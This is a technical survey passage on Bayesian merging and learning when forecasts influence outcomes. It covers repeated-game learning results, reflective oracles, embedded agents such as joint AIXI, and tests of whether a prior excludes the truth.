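An incomplete model is a convex set of probability measures, which means the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. It contains every process that has a certain feature. In the repeated-bits example, these are the processes in which each even-numbered bit matches the bit before it, however the odd-numbered bits arise. Another of Kosoy's examples has three possible observations and requires each to have probability at least 0.1 at every step. This covers any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

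Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge to every model on the list that contains the true process. That is, with probability 1, the distance between the forecast and the nearest measure the model allows given the data so far tends to zero. The theorem assumes nothing about the features a model leaves open, so an adversary can choose them, even in response to the forecasts.

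The forecaster's probabilities work like prices in a betting market. For each incomplete model, there are gamblers whose bets are profitable if the model is true and the forecast disagrees with it. In the sensor example, suppose the forecast gives some observation a probability of 0.05. A gambler can buy a ticket for 0.05 that pays 1 if that observation occurs, and the ticket is worth at least 0.10 under every process in the model. Kosoy sets the forecast so that the gamblers as a group can't make a net profit, whatever happens next. This limits how much any one of them can win. If the model is true, such underpricing can't continue indefinitely, because the gambler's winnings would then grow without limit.

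This convergence is weaker than strong merging. Kosoy measures distance with the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which compares the expected values of quantities that depend smoothly on the sequence. One can define it so that later differences count for less. Under such a metric, coins with biases 0.5 and 0.5001 are at most 0.0002 apart, although their total variation distance over the infinite future is 1. For the repeated bits, the theorem guarantees that the forecast probability of a match tends to 1 for the next pair and for the pair any fixed number of steps ahead.

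Unlike the log-loss guarantee, which compares the forecaster with its candidates, this one compares its forecasts with the truth. But it applies only to features that some model on the list describes. If the repetition rule is its only model, the forecaster could be as wrong as possible about the odd bits, even if they follow an equally simple rule. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. Kosoy's proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that suitable prices exist, but does not address how much computation is needed to find them.

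## What happens when the environment contains the forecaster

A coin's bias doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it, so one can fix the true process μ and ask which priors learn it. Other processes respond to the forecaster. A published forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and in a game, each player's forecasts influence the moves that the other players are trying to forecast.

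### Forecasts that change the outcome

Suppose a forecaster announces probability p for an event, and after people react to the forecast, the event has probability f(p). The forecast is consistent if it is still correct, meaning f(p) = p.

A forecast of a bank run is self-fulfilling, because the true probability of a run, f(p), rises with the announced probability p. If f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, for example, forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 each match the true probability they produce. A forecast of 0.6 leads to a true probability of about 0.65, and a forecaster who kept revising the announcement to match would end up at 1. Starting from 0.4, the same revisions would lead to 0. Accuracy doesn't determine the forecast, since announcing either 0 or 1 would be accurate.

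A forecast of a burglary can be self-defeating if the burglar reads it. Suppose the burglar strikes if the police announce a probability of at most 1/2 and stays at home otherwise. Then every forecast is off by at least 1/2, because the burglar's behavior switches abruptly at 1/2. Now suppose the probability of a burglary is a continuous function f(p) of the announced probability p. A consistent forecast, meaning one where f(p) = p, then always exists, because f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, so it equals zero somewhere.

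Randomisation can also restore consistency. If the burglar tosses a fair coin when the forecast is exactly 1/2, then 1/2 is a consistent forecast. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) discusses a program that queries which of two symbols it is more likely to print and then prints the other. The only consistent solution is a random answer that makes the program print each symbol with probability 1/2.

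Suppose the environment responds to a forecaster at every step of a binary sequence. Let p be the probability the forecaster gives to the next bit being 1. The table compares two priors under three response rules.

| True probability of a 1 | Laplace's rule | Equal mixture of coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| p | always right; the proportion of ones may settle anywhere between 0 and 1 | always right; the proportion of ones settles at 1/3 or 2/3 |
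| 1 − p | forecasts and true probabilities both tend to 1/2 | off by at least 1/9 at every second toss |
| 1 if p < 1/2, otherwise 0 | off by at least 1/2 at every toss | off by at least 1/2 at every toss |

In the first row, the true process is the prior itself, so every prior is correct. In the second row, Laplace's rule merges weakly with its process, but the mixture doesn't merge with its own process in any sense. An excess of ones raises the forecast and lowers the true probability, which keeps the proportion of ones near 1/2. Laplace's forecast depends on that proportion, while the mixture's depends on the lead of ones over zeros, which is never zero after an odd number of tosses.

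Each prior ξ therefore has its own true process, μ_ξ. Absolute continuity now requires μ_ξ ≪ ξ, and changing the prior changes both sides. Adding the missing process to a prior may not help, because the environment may respond to the new prior with a different process. Putnam's diagonal construction also depended on the forecaster, but it produced a fixed sequence that some other forecaster could learn. An opponent who reacts to the forecasts can defeat whoever is making them. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, notes that such an opponent exists for every forecasting rule, Bayesian or not.

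### Players who forecast one another

Kalai and Lehrer study players who play the same game infinitely often, see one another's moves and discount later payoffs. A strategy gives the probabilities of a player's actions after every history. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and chooses a best response, a strategy with the highest expected payoff under that prior. The strategies the players choose generate the true process μ. A player's ξ combines their own strategy with their prior over the others'.

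A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching.

Kalai and Lehrer prove that in infinitely repeated games, if μ is absolutely continuous with respect to every player's ξ, then for every ε > 0, play eventually comes within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium. By the merging theorem, the players' forecasts become accurate, and best responses to accurate forecasts are close to equilibrium play. A prior that gives positive weight to the opponents' actual strategies satisfies absolute continuity. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that the same condition doesn't guarantee approximate equilibrium play in long but finite games.

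The condition holds, for example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 per period if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each period's payoff counts 0.9 times as much as the previous period's.

Wyeth and colleagues describe an example from Kalai and Lehrer in which the players consider only grim-trigger strategies. The strategy g_t cooperates until someone defects or period t arrives, and defects from then on. The strategy g_∞ never defects first. The best response to any prior over these strategies is also a grim-trigger strategy. Once anyone has defected, the opponent will defect forever, so the player should too. Until then, the player only has to decide when to defect first. So if each player's prior gives positive weight to every grim-trigger strategy, it gives positive weight to the one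 the other player chooses.

Suppose each player gives g_∞ a weight of 1/2 and each g_t a weight of 2^(−(t+1)). Cooperating until the other player defects is worth about 20.5 in total discounted payoff, and defecting immediately is worth 12.25, so both players cooperate forever. After ten periods, each is 99.9% certain that the other is using g_∞. If each player instead starts 95% certain that the other will defect in period 1, defecting immediately is worth at least 10.15 and cooperating at most 10.05, so both defect forever. In both cases the players learn to predict each other and play a Nash equilibrium, but which equilibrium they play depends on their priors.

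The theorem concerns the moves that players actually make, and players may still be wrong about what their opponents would do in situations that never arise. Suppose each player would cooperate whatever happened but is certain that the other is using g_∞. Both cooperate forever for fear of a punishment that neither would carry out. Their strategies are not a Nash equilibrium, because either could gain by defecting. But two players who do use g_∞ would make the same moves, and their strategies are an equilibrium. Nachbar explains that Kalai and Lehrer's proof uses this idea in general, constructing an equilibrium by replacing the players' actual responses to moves that never occur with the responses their opponents expected.

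### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from the mismatcher if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each side with probability 1/2 in every period.

Nachbar considers players who give positive probability to exactly three strategies for the opponent: tossing a fair coin, always playing heads and always playing tails. Such a player can learn any of the three. But a player who learns that the opponent always plays heads should exploit this, and none of the three strategies responds to what the opponent does, so the best response is not among them.

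One best response is to observe the opponent's first move and then act as if it will always be repeated. If both players do this and both start with heads, then from period 2 onwards the matcher always plays heads and the mismatcher always plays tails. The mismatcher correctly predicts heads and wins every time. The matcher has seen heads followed by tails, which rules out both constant strategies and leaves only the fair coin. Both actions now look equally good to the matcher, who keeps playing heads. After a hundred losses, the matcher still forecasts tails with probability 1/2. Whatever the opening moves, one player ends up losing every round while forecasting a fair coin.

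Players who forecast with Laplace's rule also fail to predict each other. Their forecasts tend to 1/2, but unless a player's forecast is exactly 1/2, that player has a strictly better action and plays it with certainty. The forecasts are therefore off by about 1/2. Yet in the long run each player shows heads half the time, so someone who only counted heads might conclude that they had reached equilibrium. Nachbar notes that their moves typically follow patterns over time that random play wouldn't have.

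### Broad priors and best responses

Longer lists of strategies don't solve the problem. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003), published in 2005, Nachbar considers three conditions on the strategies that the players' priors cover:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict any strategy on the opponent's list, at least in the almost-weak sense.
- Consistency: each player has a best response on their own list, which is the list that the opponent's prior covers.
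- Diversity: if one player's list contains a deterministic strategy, the other's contains every strategy that translates its actions in a fixed way, such as by playing tails whenever it plays heads.

Nachbar proves that these conditions can't all hold in a large class of two-player games. In these games, the payoff a player can guarantee by committing to one action is lower than the payoff they could guarantee if they knew the opponent's probabilities before choosing. In matching pennies, these payoffs are −1 and 0. The result holds however patient the players are, even if they only approximately maximise their payoffs.

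The proof gives every deterministic strategy an "evil twin". For a matcher's strategy s, the twin computes what s will do after each history and plays the opposite. Diversity guarantees that the twin is on the mismatcher's list. Learnability guarantees that a matcher who used s against the twin would learn to expect a loss in nearly every period, and would then do better by switching. So s is not a best response to the matcher's prior. Randomising between such strategies doesn't help, because a randomised strategy is optimal only if every deterministic strategy it might follow is optimal too. Therefore no strategy on the matcher's list is a best response, which contradicts consistency.

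Lists defined by a limit on complexity usually satisfy diversity, because a program that carries out s needs only a few extra instructions to carry out the twin of s instead. A best response has to exploit everything a player with that prior can learn, which makes it more complex than any strategy on the list. Nachbar credits a similar observation about Bayesian forecasters in general to Dawid (1985). The consequence, described in Nachbar (1997, the published version of the 1996 paper), is that each optimising player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

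The theorem doesn't imply that prediction must fail, or even that failure is likely. Two players who begin in equilibrium, with correct beliefs about each other, predict each other perfectly. But Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is supposed to explain how players reach equilibrium, and assuming that they start there leaves this unexplained. Miller and Sanchirico make a similar objection to assuming that all players choose from one countable list. There are uncountably many such lists, so players who agree on one in advance have already done most of the learning.

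### Learning only what optimal players do

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar requires players to learn too much. An evil twin may hurt the player who uses it as well as the opponent, and an optimising player would never use such a strategy. Norman therefore requires players to predict only the play that results when both choose approximately optimal strategies from the lists.

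In one of Norman's examples, two players each choose heads or tails. Both get 2 if the first plays heads and the second tails, both get 1 if the reverse happens, and both get 0 if they choose the same side. If the first player always plays heads, the evil twin also always plays heads, and both get 0. But a second player who had learned to expect heads would switch to tails and get 2.

This weaker requirement is enough for play to approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, and Norman shows that it is compatible with broad priors in many coordination games. In one result, the players know a limit on how many past moves the other's strategy uses, and they spread their priors evenly over all strategies within that limit. If the limit is high enough, some approximately optimal strategies within it allow the players to learn to predict each other. The players have to know the limit because otherwise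 an opponent's strategy could keep introducing new behaviour forever.

The reply doesn't work for matching pennies. In that game, whatever hurts one player helps the other, so the evil twin's behaviour is also optimal. Norman proves that the conflict remains in such games, at least when the players are impatient enough.

### Opponents with unknown payoffs

Nachbar's result applies to players with diverse priors. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) proves that prediction fails under every prior when players don't know each other's exact payoffs.

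In their version of matching pennies, a small random amount changes each payoff once, before play begins. Both players know the distribution of these amounts, but each sees only their own payoffs. They may be patient or impatient and may use any method to learn from past moves. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every set of payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player's average squared forecast error doesn't tend to zero. Even almost-weak merging therefore fails, and play doesn't approach a Nash equilibrium.

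The proof is simplest for players who care only about the current period. Suppose both forecast well. If the matcher is sure to play heads, the mismatcher foresees this and plays tails. But the matcher foresees that too and would rather play tails. With any other pair of certain moves, one player would also want to switch, so at least one player must randomise.

A rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. With the original payoffs, the mismatcher is indifferent only if the probability that the matcher plays heads is exactly 1/2. If the mismatcher values a win with heads at 1.01 instead of 1, the required probability is 2.01/4.01, or about 0.5012. The mismatcher's forecast depends only on the prior and past moves, so after ten periods there are at most 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible forecasts. Because the payoffs come from a continuum, the chance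 that any of these forecasts makes the player exactly indifferent is zero. The same argument applies to every other period, so the chance that the player is ever exactly indifferent is also zero.

Patient players are harder to analyse because they might reward and punish each other in predictable ways. Foster and Young use the fact that one player's gains nearly equal the other's losses. Each player can secure about zero by tossing a fair coin, so if both forecast well, neither can expect much more than zero. If one player's next move were predictable, the opponent could expect more than that, so both must randomise for many periods in a row. To randomise, they must again be exactly indifferent between their moves, which has probability zero.

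A player who knows the distribution of payoffs can combine it with past moves to make forecasts that are correct on average over all the opponents they might be facing. Foster and Young's theorem implies that these forecasts are still wrong for almost every particular opponent. For example, if half of the possible opponents would play heads and half tails, a forecast of 1/2 may be right on average, but the actual opponent is certain to play one or the other.

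The theorem depends on players never choosing an action that is even slightly worse than another. Norman reports a theorem by Noguchi that suitable priors do lead to approximate equilibrium, under a condition on complexity, when players' behaviour is only nearly optimal and varies smoothly with their expected payoffs.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that also treats its own actions as part of the data it is trying to explain. They start from AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which chooses actions to maximise its expected reward under a universal mixture of environments. Each environment assigns probabilities to the agent's percepts (its observations and rewards) given its actions. The actions come from outside the environment, as a player's do in a video game.

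Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that applies Solomonoff's prior M to the whole record of alternating actions and percepts. It forecasts the next percept by conditioning on the record so far and the action it is about to take.

When the environment contains the agent, the agent's own actions count as evidence about the world. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two candidate worlds. In the first, it takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and always gets a reward. In the second, it takes action 1 with probability 0.1 and never gets a reward. If the agent takes action 1, the weight of the first candidate rises to 0.9, and so does the forecast probability of a reward, even though the action doesn't affect the reward in either candidate. Standard AIXI wouldn't treat its action as evidence, so its forecast would remain 0.5.

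Joint AIXI's forecasts aren't guaranteed to converge, even though M's class is wide. No program in the mixture can perform the calculation the agent uses to choose its actions, so the joint record may come from a process outside M's class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

They prove that forecasts can then fail in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the action just taken. This is the earlier example of the repeated bits, with actions as the odd-numbered bits and percepts as the even-numbered ones. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct percepts tends to zero. Under AIXI's own mixture, this probability stays above a positive constant, because the mixture gives positive weight to the copying environment whatever the actions are.

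As with the repeated bits, normalising M solves the problem, here and in every deterministic environment where the interaction never ends. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to random environments but leave the question open. They also describe another mixture that weights each candidate only by how well it has predicted the percepts, not the actions. This mixture dominates AIXI's, so it learns the copying environment without normalisation.

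These theorems are only about predicting percepts. Joint AIXI's policy might never produce the adversarial actions, so the results don't establish whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. They also don't cover environments that can alter the agent's computation. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring model this case by making the agent a collection of bits inside the environment. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the mismatch between the agent and its hypotheses disappears if both have access to the same reflective oracle.

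## Reflective oracles and priors that include the forecaster

Joint AIXI's forecasts can fail because no program in its mixture can perform the agent's own calculation. Adding the agent to the mixture would change the agent, and the new mixture would not include the changed agent. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem by giving every program, including the forecaster's, access to one oracle that answers questions about all of them.

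### A program that contradicts its own forecast

A reflective oracle answers questions about whether a program, given a history as input, has a probability above p of printing a 1, where p is a threshold between 0 and 1. The program may toss coins and query the same oracle. If the program is certain to print either a 0 or a 1, the oracle must answer yes when the probability of a 1 is above p and no when it is below p. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose between them at random. Each call gets an independent answer, so the probability of a yes to each question describes the oracle completely.

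The earlier program, which prints whichever symbol it is less likely to print, queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing a 1 is above 1/2. It prints a 0 on a yes and a 1 on a no. (A standard theorem lets a program obtain its own source code.) Always answering yes would be wrong, because the program would then never print a 1, and always answering no would be wrong, because the program would then always print a 1. Answering yes 30% of the time fails too, because the program would then print a 1 with probability 0.7, which is above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time.

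The oracle can avoid the contradiction only by answering yes with probability exactly 1/2. The program then prints a 1 with probability 1/2, which equals the threshold, so the oracle may answer randomly.

Satisfying every program at once is harder, because infinitely many of them query the oracle about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that a consistent set of answers exists. Random answers make this possible because the probability of a yes can change gradually, whereas a definite answer has to jump from no to yes. They also show how to turn a finite set of queries into a game whose Nash equilibria give the answers, provided the programs involved query the oracle only about one another and only a limited number of times.

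### Filling in lost probability

Suppose that, after some history, a program prints a 1 with probability 0.5, prints a 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever without printing anything. The oracle must then answer as if the probability of a 1 were some number q between 0.5 and 0.8, with a yes for every threshold below q and a no for every threshold above it. The choice of q divides the missing 0.3 between the two symbols, and the definition doesn't restrict how. Wyeth and colleagues call the result the completion of the program's semimeasure. It is a proper measure because the completed probabilities of 0 and 1 always add up to 1.

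A program with access to the oracle can find q by repeated halving. It asks about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow q to an interval of width 1/1,024. If a threshold equals q, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves q at the edge of the remaining interval, so the search still converges to it.

### A mixture that belongs to its own class

No program can list all the computable measures and nothing else, and the forecasts of Solomonoff's mixture M are only limit computable. With a reflective oracle, listing all programs is enough, because completion turns each one into a measure. A program with the oracle can also compute each measure's forecasts to any precision.

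If the measures have computable weights that add up to 1, a program with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts and print symbols with those probabilities. That program is on the list, so the mixture belongs to the class it dominates. Weights of the form 2^(−K), as in Solomonoff's prior, are harder to handle because programs can only approximate them from below and their sum is less than 1. Wyeth and colleagues handle them with a program that uses its own completed forecasts, with the oracle filling in the missing probability. The result still belongs to the class and dominates every member.

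Putnam's construction has a different outcome when ξ is the reflective mixture. A program can query the oracle at each step about whether ξ's forecast of a 1 is above 1/2, then print 0 if it is and 1 if it is not. The mixture includes this program, so ξ's forecasts must converge to the process's true probabilities. Whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, the next symbol is certain and the forecast is off by more than 1/2. If the process has weight 2⁻²⁰, the expected total squared error is at most 6.9, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 28. From some point on, the forecast is exactly 1/2, and the symbols behave more and more like tosses of a fair coin.

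A sum over infinitely many programs can equal exactly 1/2 because some of those programs never print anything, and the total depends on how the oracle completes them. Wyeth and colleagues make the same point about players who must be exactly indifferent between two moves.

The existence proof doesn't show how to compute the oracle's answers. In 2016 Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning that for each question a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's probability of answering yes. With such an oracle, the reflective mixture's forecasts are limit computable, as M's are.

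Other reflective oracles are much further from computable. The definition leaves some completions open, and an oracle can store arbitrary information in them. For any process, however incomputable, some reflective oracle brings it into the class. Choosing that oracle requires knowing the process, so this doesn't help a forecaster who is trying to learn it.

### Strategies that can predict one another

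Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires each player's prior to cover the strategies that the others actually use. If the others are rational, they play best responses to their own priors. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains best responses to priors over the class itself. The grim-trigger strategies contain best responses to priors over themselves, but they form a very small class. Wyeth and colleagues use the class of all strategies that a randomised program can carry out with access to a shared reflective oracle. This class includes every computable strategy.

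To show that this class contains the best responses, they first estimate the value of each action. A program with the oracle can do this to any precision, because discounting makes distant rewards negligible. However precise the estimates are, they can't reveal an exact tie, so the final choice uses a method from Fallenstein and colleagues. If actions a and b have values V(a) and V(b) between 0 and 1, write a program that prints a 1 with probability

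(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2,

and ask the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is yes if a is better and no if b is better. In a tie the answer may be random, but then both actions are equally good. Following the oracle's answer is therefore always a best response, and it is a strategy in the class.

Fallenstein and colleagues had already shown that players who choose this way in a game played once play a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if the matcher were more likely to play heads, the mismatcher's question would have a definite answer, tails. The answer to the matcher's question would then be tails too, which contradicts the assumption. The only consistent answers make both players choose each side with probability 1/2.

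Wyeth and colleagues extend this to players who have to learn each other's strategies. Each player uses a dominant member of the class as the prior for every opponent and plays a best response. If the game is known and infinitely repeated, with computable payoffs and moves that everyone sees, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem implies that, for every ε > 0, play almost surely comes within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium and stays there. In matching pennies between players who care mainly about the current round, both end up choosing each side about half the time. The randomness comes from how the oracle answers when the two choices are tied. The players themselves don't need to randomise, because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response.

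This solution took a decade to develop. Wyeth and colleagues credit Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor with extending reflective oracles in 2015 from single games to decisions over time. They credit Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's 2016 paper with the first solution to the grain-of-truth problem, but say it focused on unknown games and did not correctly prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's setting.

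Nachbar's impossibility theorem doesn't apply because its proof assumes that a randomised strategy on a player's list has deterministic versions on the list too. This fails for a strategy that, at each step t, uses the oracle to find which action the t-th program on the list is more likely to take, then takes the other one. If the t-th program is deterministic, the strategy never takes that program's action at step t, so no deterministic program on the list is a possible version of the strategy.

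Foster and Young's theorem is also compatible with the reflective-oracle result, which covers only payoffs that a program can compute. The theorem applies to almost every set of payoffs drawn from a continuum. There are only countably many computable payoffs, so they have probability zero under Foster and Young's assumptions. If actual payoffs can be arbitrary real numbers, the reflective class doesn't overcome their objection.

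### Unknown games and Thompson sampling

When the game is unknown, a Bayesian player may never try the actions that would reveal it. Suppose a player can stay outside a door and receive 0.5 in every period. It believes the rewards behind the door are 0 forever with probability 0.9 and 1 forever with probability 0.1. Going through has an expected reward of 0.1 per period, so the player stays outside and never learns what is behind the door. If the rewards there are in fact 1, the player forecasts its own observations perfectly but receives 0.5 per period forever when it could have received 1.

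Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling for unknown games. The player draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts optimally for that environment over a stretch that carries most of the remaining discounted weight, and then draws again. In the example, each draw has a 10% chance of sending the player through the door, so the chance that it has gone through is 99% after 44 draws.

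Suppose all players use Thompson sampling over the environments that programs with the shared oracle can generate, with computable weights that sum to 1. Then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know the rules, or even that other players exist. If the oracle is limit computable, their strategies are as well.

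This measure of success evaluates a strategy only from the current history onward, so, like almost-weak merging, it does not rule out irreversible mistakes. If the rewards behind the door are 0, a Thompson sampler almost surely goes through eventually and loses all future reward, but its strategy then counts as optimal because no other strategy would do better from that point.

### Learning limits on the next bit

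Reflective oracles also help with processes that are only partly lawful. For such a process, a program can supply lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. For example, if a sensor replaces the true reading with a fair coin toss 20% of the time, this probability stays between 0.1 and 0.9. For the repeated bits, the limits are 0 and 1 at odd steps, and both equal the previous bit at even steps.

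Kusum proves that under any process that obeys the limits, computable or not, the reflective mixture's forecasts almost surely approach the range between them. Let d_t be the distance from the forecast at step t to the nearest point of that range, and let b be the length in bits of a program for the limits, plus a constant. Then

E_μ[d_1² + d_2² + …] ≤ (b ln 2) / 2.

If b totals 30 bits, the right-hand side is about 10.4. The expected number of forecasts that lie more than 0.1 outside the range is therefore at most about 1,040.

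The proof compares the mixture with a corrected version of itself. The corrected forecaster copies the mixture's forecast when it lies within the limits and otherwise uses the nearest limit. A program with the oracle can do this, so the corrected forecaster belongs to the class. With b = 30, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds the corrected forecaster's by at most 30 bits on any sequence.

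Every correction lowers the expected loss. Suppose the limits are 0.1 and 0.9 and the mixture forecasts 0.05. Moving the forecast to 0.1 lowers the expected loss by about 0.03 bits if the true probability is 0.1, and by more if it is higher. The mixture can therefore make this forecast only about 1,000 times in expectation before the total difference would exceed 30 bits.

The same argument doesn't work for M, because a corrected version of M may not be among M's candidates. Computing it requires M's forecasts, which programs can't even approximate from below. The reflective class, by contrast, contains every forecaster that a program can compute from the reflective mixture's forecasts.

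Kosoy's forecaster learns more kinds of incomplete models, but only those on a list supplied in advance, and the theorem gives no rate. Kusum's models are simpler, but the reflective mixture learns all of them without being designed for any, and the number of errors is bounded. A similar bound holds for forecasts about several bits at once, although it grows with the number of bits. For events that depend on the next eight bits, with the same 30 bits of description, up to about 9,150 forecasts can be more than 0.1 outside the range.

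As a special case, the reflective mixture learns the repeated bits without normalising, and it also learns random partial rules. Whether the normalised version of ordinary M learns them is still an open question.

### Agents that predict a universe containing themselves

Kalai and Lehrer's players predict their opponents but treat their own strategy as known. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) studies agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that generates the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. The agent updates its weights on these hypotheses after its own actions as well as after observations and rewards, so its choices count as evidence about everything else, as they do for joint AIXI.

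This changes how the agent behaves towards agents similar to itself. Suppose an agent plays one round of the earlier prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy and believes that, whichever move it makes, the copy will make the same one with probability 0.9. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 · 3 = 2.7 and defecting 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 4 = 1.3, so the agent cooperates. A player who treats the other's move as independent of its own would defect, because defecting raises its payoff by 1 whatever the other does.

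The convergence theorem states that the agent's forecasts, including those of its own actions, merge strongly with the actual universe if the agent's prior dominates that universe. This follows directly from Blackwell and Dubins. The dominance condition is hard to satisfy because the actual universe contains the agent, so the universe is a μ_ξ that changes with the prior. Meulemans and colleagues point out that μ_ξ also changes with the agent's method of planning.

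Reflective oracles make it possible to satisfy this condition. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the environment and all the agents in it are computed by programs that use the same oracle, the resulting universe belongs to the class, even when the agents plan over an infinite future. The agents then learn to predict themselves and one another. Their play approaches a state in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with the other agents' choices. This state need not be a Nash equilibrium.

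Meulemans and colleagues object that when programs run forever, reflective oracles arbitrarily assign the lost probability to 0 or 1. This can alter the mixture's forecasts for reasons unrelated to simplicity or evidence, although it doesn't prevent convergence. They prove that there is a different oracle that answers questions only about the mixture's own forecasts and leaves out the lost probability. But this oracle requires all agents to share one prior, and each agent can consult it only a limited number of times per action. The agents then can't plan exactly over an infinite future, so they use approximations that improve with time.

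Accurate self-prediction doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Some of the agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on forecasts of their own behaviour after that. Meulemans and colleagues construct a prior and an environment for which such an agent never approaches a best response, even though the prior dominates the actual universe.

### The shared oracle and what lies beyond it

These results about games require all parties to use the same oracle, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must choose a side. It is an equilibrium for both to keep left, or for both to keep right. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so one oracle makes both drivers keep left and another makes both keep right. Drivers who share either oracle pass safely at their first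 meeting, before they have learned anything. If each driver uses a different one, they collide, even though both expected to pass safely.

Repeated play would give the drivers a chance to learn, but a strategy that depends on one oracle may lie outside the class defined by another. Sharing an oracle therefore gives the drivers part of what they were supposed to learn. Miller and Sanchirico's objection to players who share a countable list of strategies applies here too. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of a shared oracle is hard to justify, but tentatively suggest that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is harmless for one forecaster facing a process that doesn't consult any oracle, because every reflective class contains all the computable measures.

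Nobody can run any of these forecasters exactly. Approximating a limit-computable oracle has the same drawback as approximating M, because any program that stops in time to make a forecast fails to learn some computable sequence. The theorems about games also don't cover players who stop approximating the oracle at different stages.

The class is still countable, so it leaves out most coin biases. An opponent with more computing power can also still defeat the reflective mixture. If the reflective oracle is limit computable, a program with a halting oracle can use Putnam's construction to write a sequence on which the mixture never gives the next symbol a probability above 0.51. Programs with only the reflective oracle can't do this, because the oracle's answers at exact ties are random.

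Kusum proves that the mixture's forecasts are calibrated on every sequence, including the one built with the halting oracle. If infinitely many forecasts fall well inside some range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, the proportion of ones that follow them tends towards that range, provided forecasts near its ends count for less. On the halting-oracle sequence, a 0 follows every forecast above 0.6 and a 1 follows every forecast below 0.4. Because the forecasts are calibrated, only finitely many can be that high or that low, so they eventually stay close to 1/2, even though a fixed procedure determines every symbol.

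## Signs in the data that the prior excludes the truth

Every condition for merging compares the prior ξ with the true process μ, and someone who has only the forecasts and the outcomes can't make that comparison. An outcome to which the forecaster gave probability zero refutes the prior at once, but otherwise a finite record can't settle whether μ ≪ ξ. The record could have come from ξ, in which case absolute continuity holds, or from a process that matches ξ up to the present and then does something that ξ rules out. For example, if a forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, the coin could still be fair for a million tosses and have bias 0.6 from then on.

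Evidence against a prior can still accumulate. A tester can compare the prior's forecasts with those of a rival or with the observed frequencies of outcomes.

### Comparison with a rival

Before seeing any data, the tester chooses a rival process ν and then tracks the ratio

R_t = ν(x_1…x_t) / ξ(x_1…x_t).

This ratio is the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at the forecaster's odds. Suppose the forecaster is right and the gambler stops on reaching 1/α. Bets at fair odds can't raise the expected capital above 1. If the chance of reaching 1/α is p, then p · (1/α) is at most 1, so p is at most α. This result, Ville's inequality, bounds the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α, so the tester can check the ratio after every toss. With α = 0.01, the tester rejects the prior as soon as the ratio reaches 100.

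The tester has to choose the rival before seeing the data, because after any seven coin tosses one can find a rival that predicted them all with certainty. Its likelihood ratio against a forecaster who always gave each outcome probability 1/2 is 128.

A forecaster's score means little without a rival's score to compare it with. Foster and Vohra (2011) point out in *Calibration* that judging a logarithmic loss requires knowing how unpredictable the process is. A loss of one bit per toss is the best anyone can expect on a fair coin, but very poor on a sequence that follows a simple rule.

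The table applies the test to the forecaster who allows only biases 1/3 and 2/3. The two rivals are a fair coin and Laplace's rule. Laplace's rule suits a tester who suspects that neither of the forecaster's biases is right but doesn't know the right one.

| Ones | Zeros | Forecaster's weight on bias 2/3 | Ratio, fair coin as rival | Ratio, Laplace's rule as rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.500 | 11 | 2 |
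| 40 | 40 | 0.500 | 111 | 15 |
| 55 | 45 | 0.999 | 23 | 5 |
| 105 | 95 | 0.999 | 8,142 | 922 |

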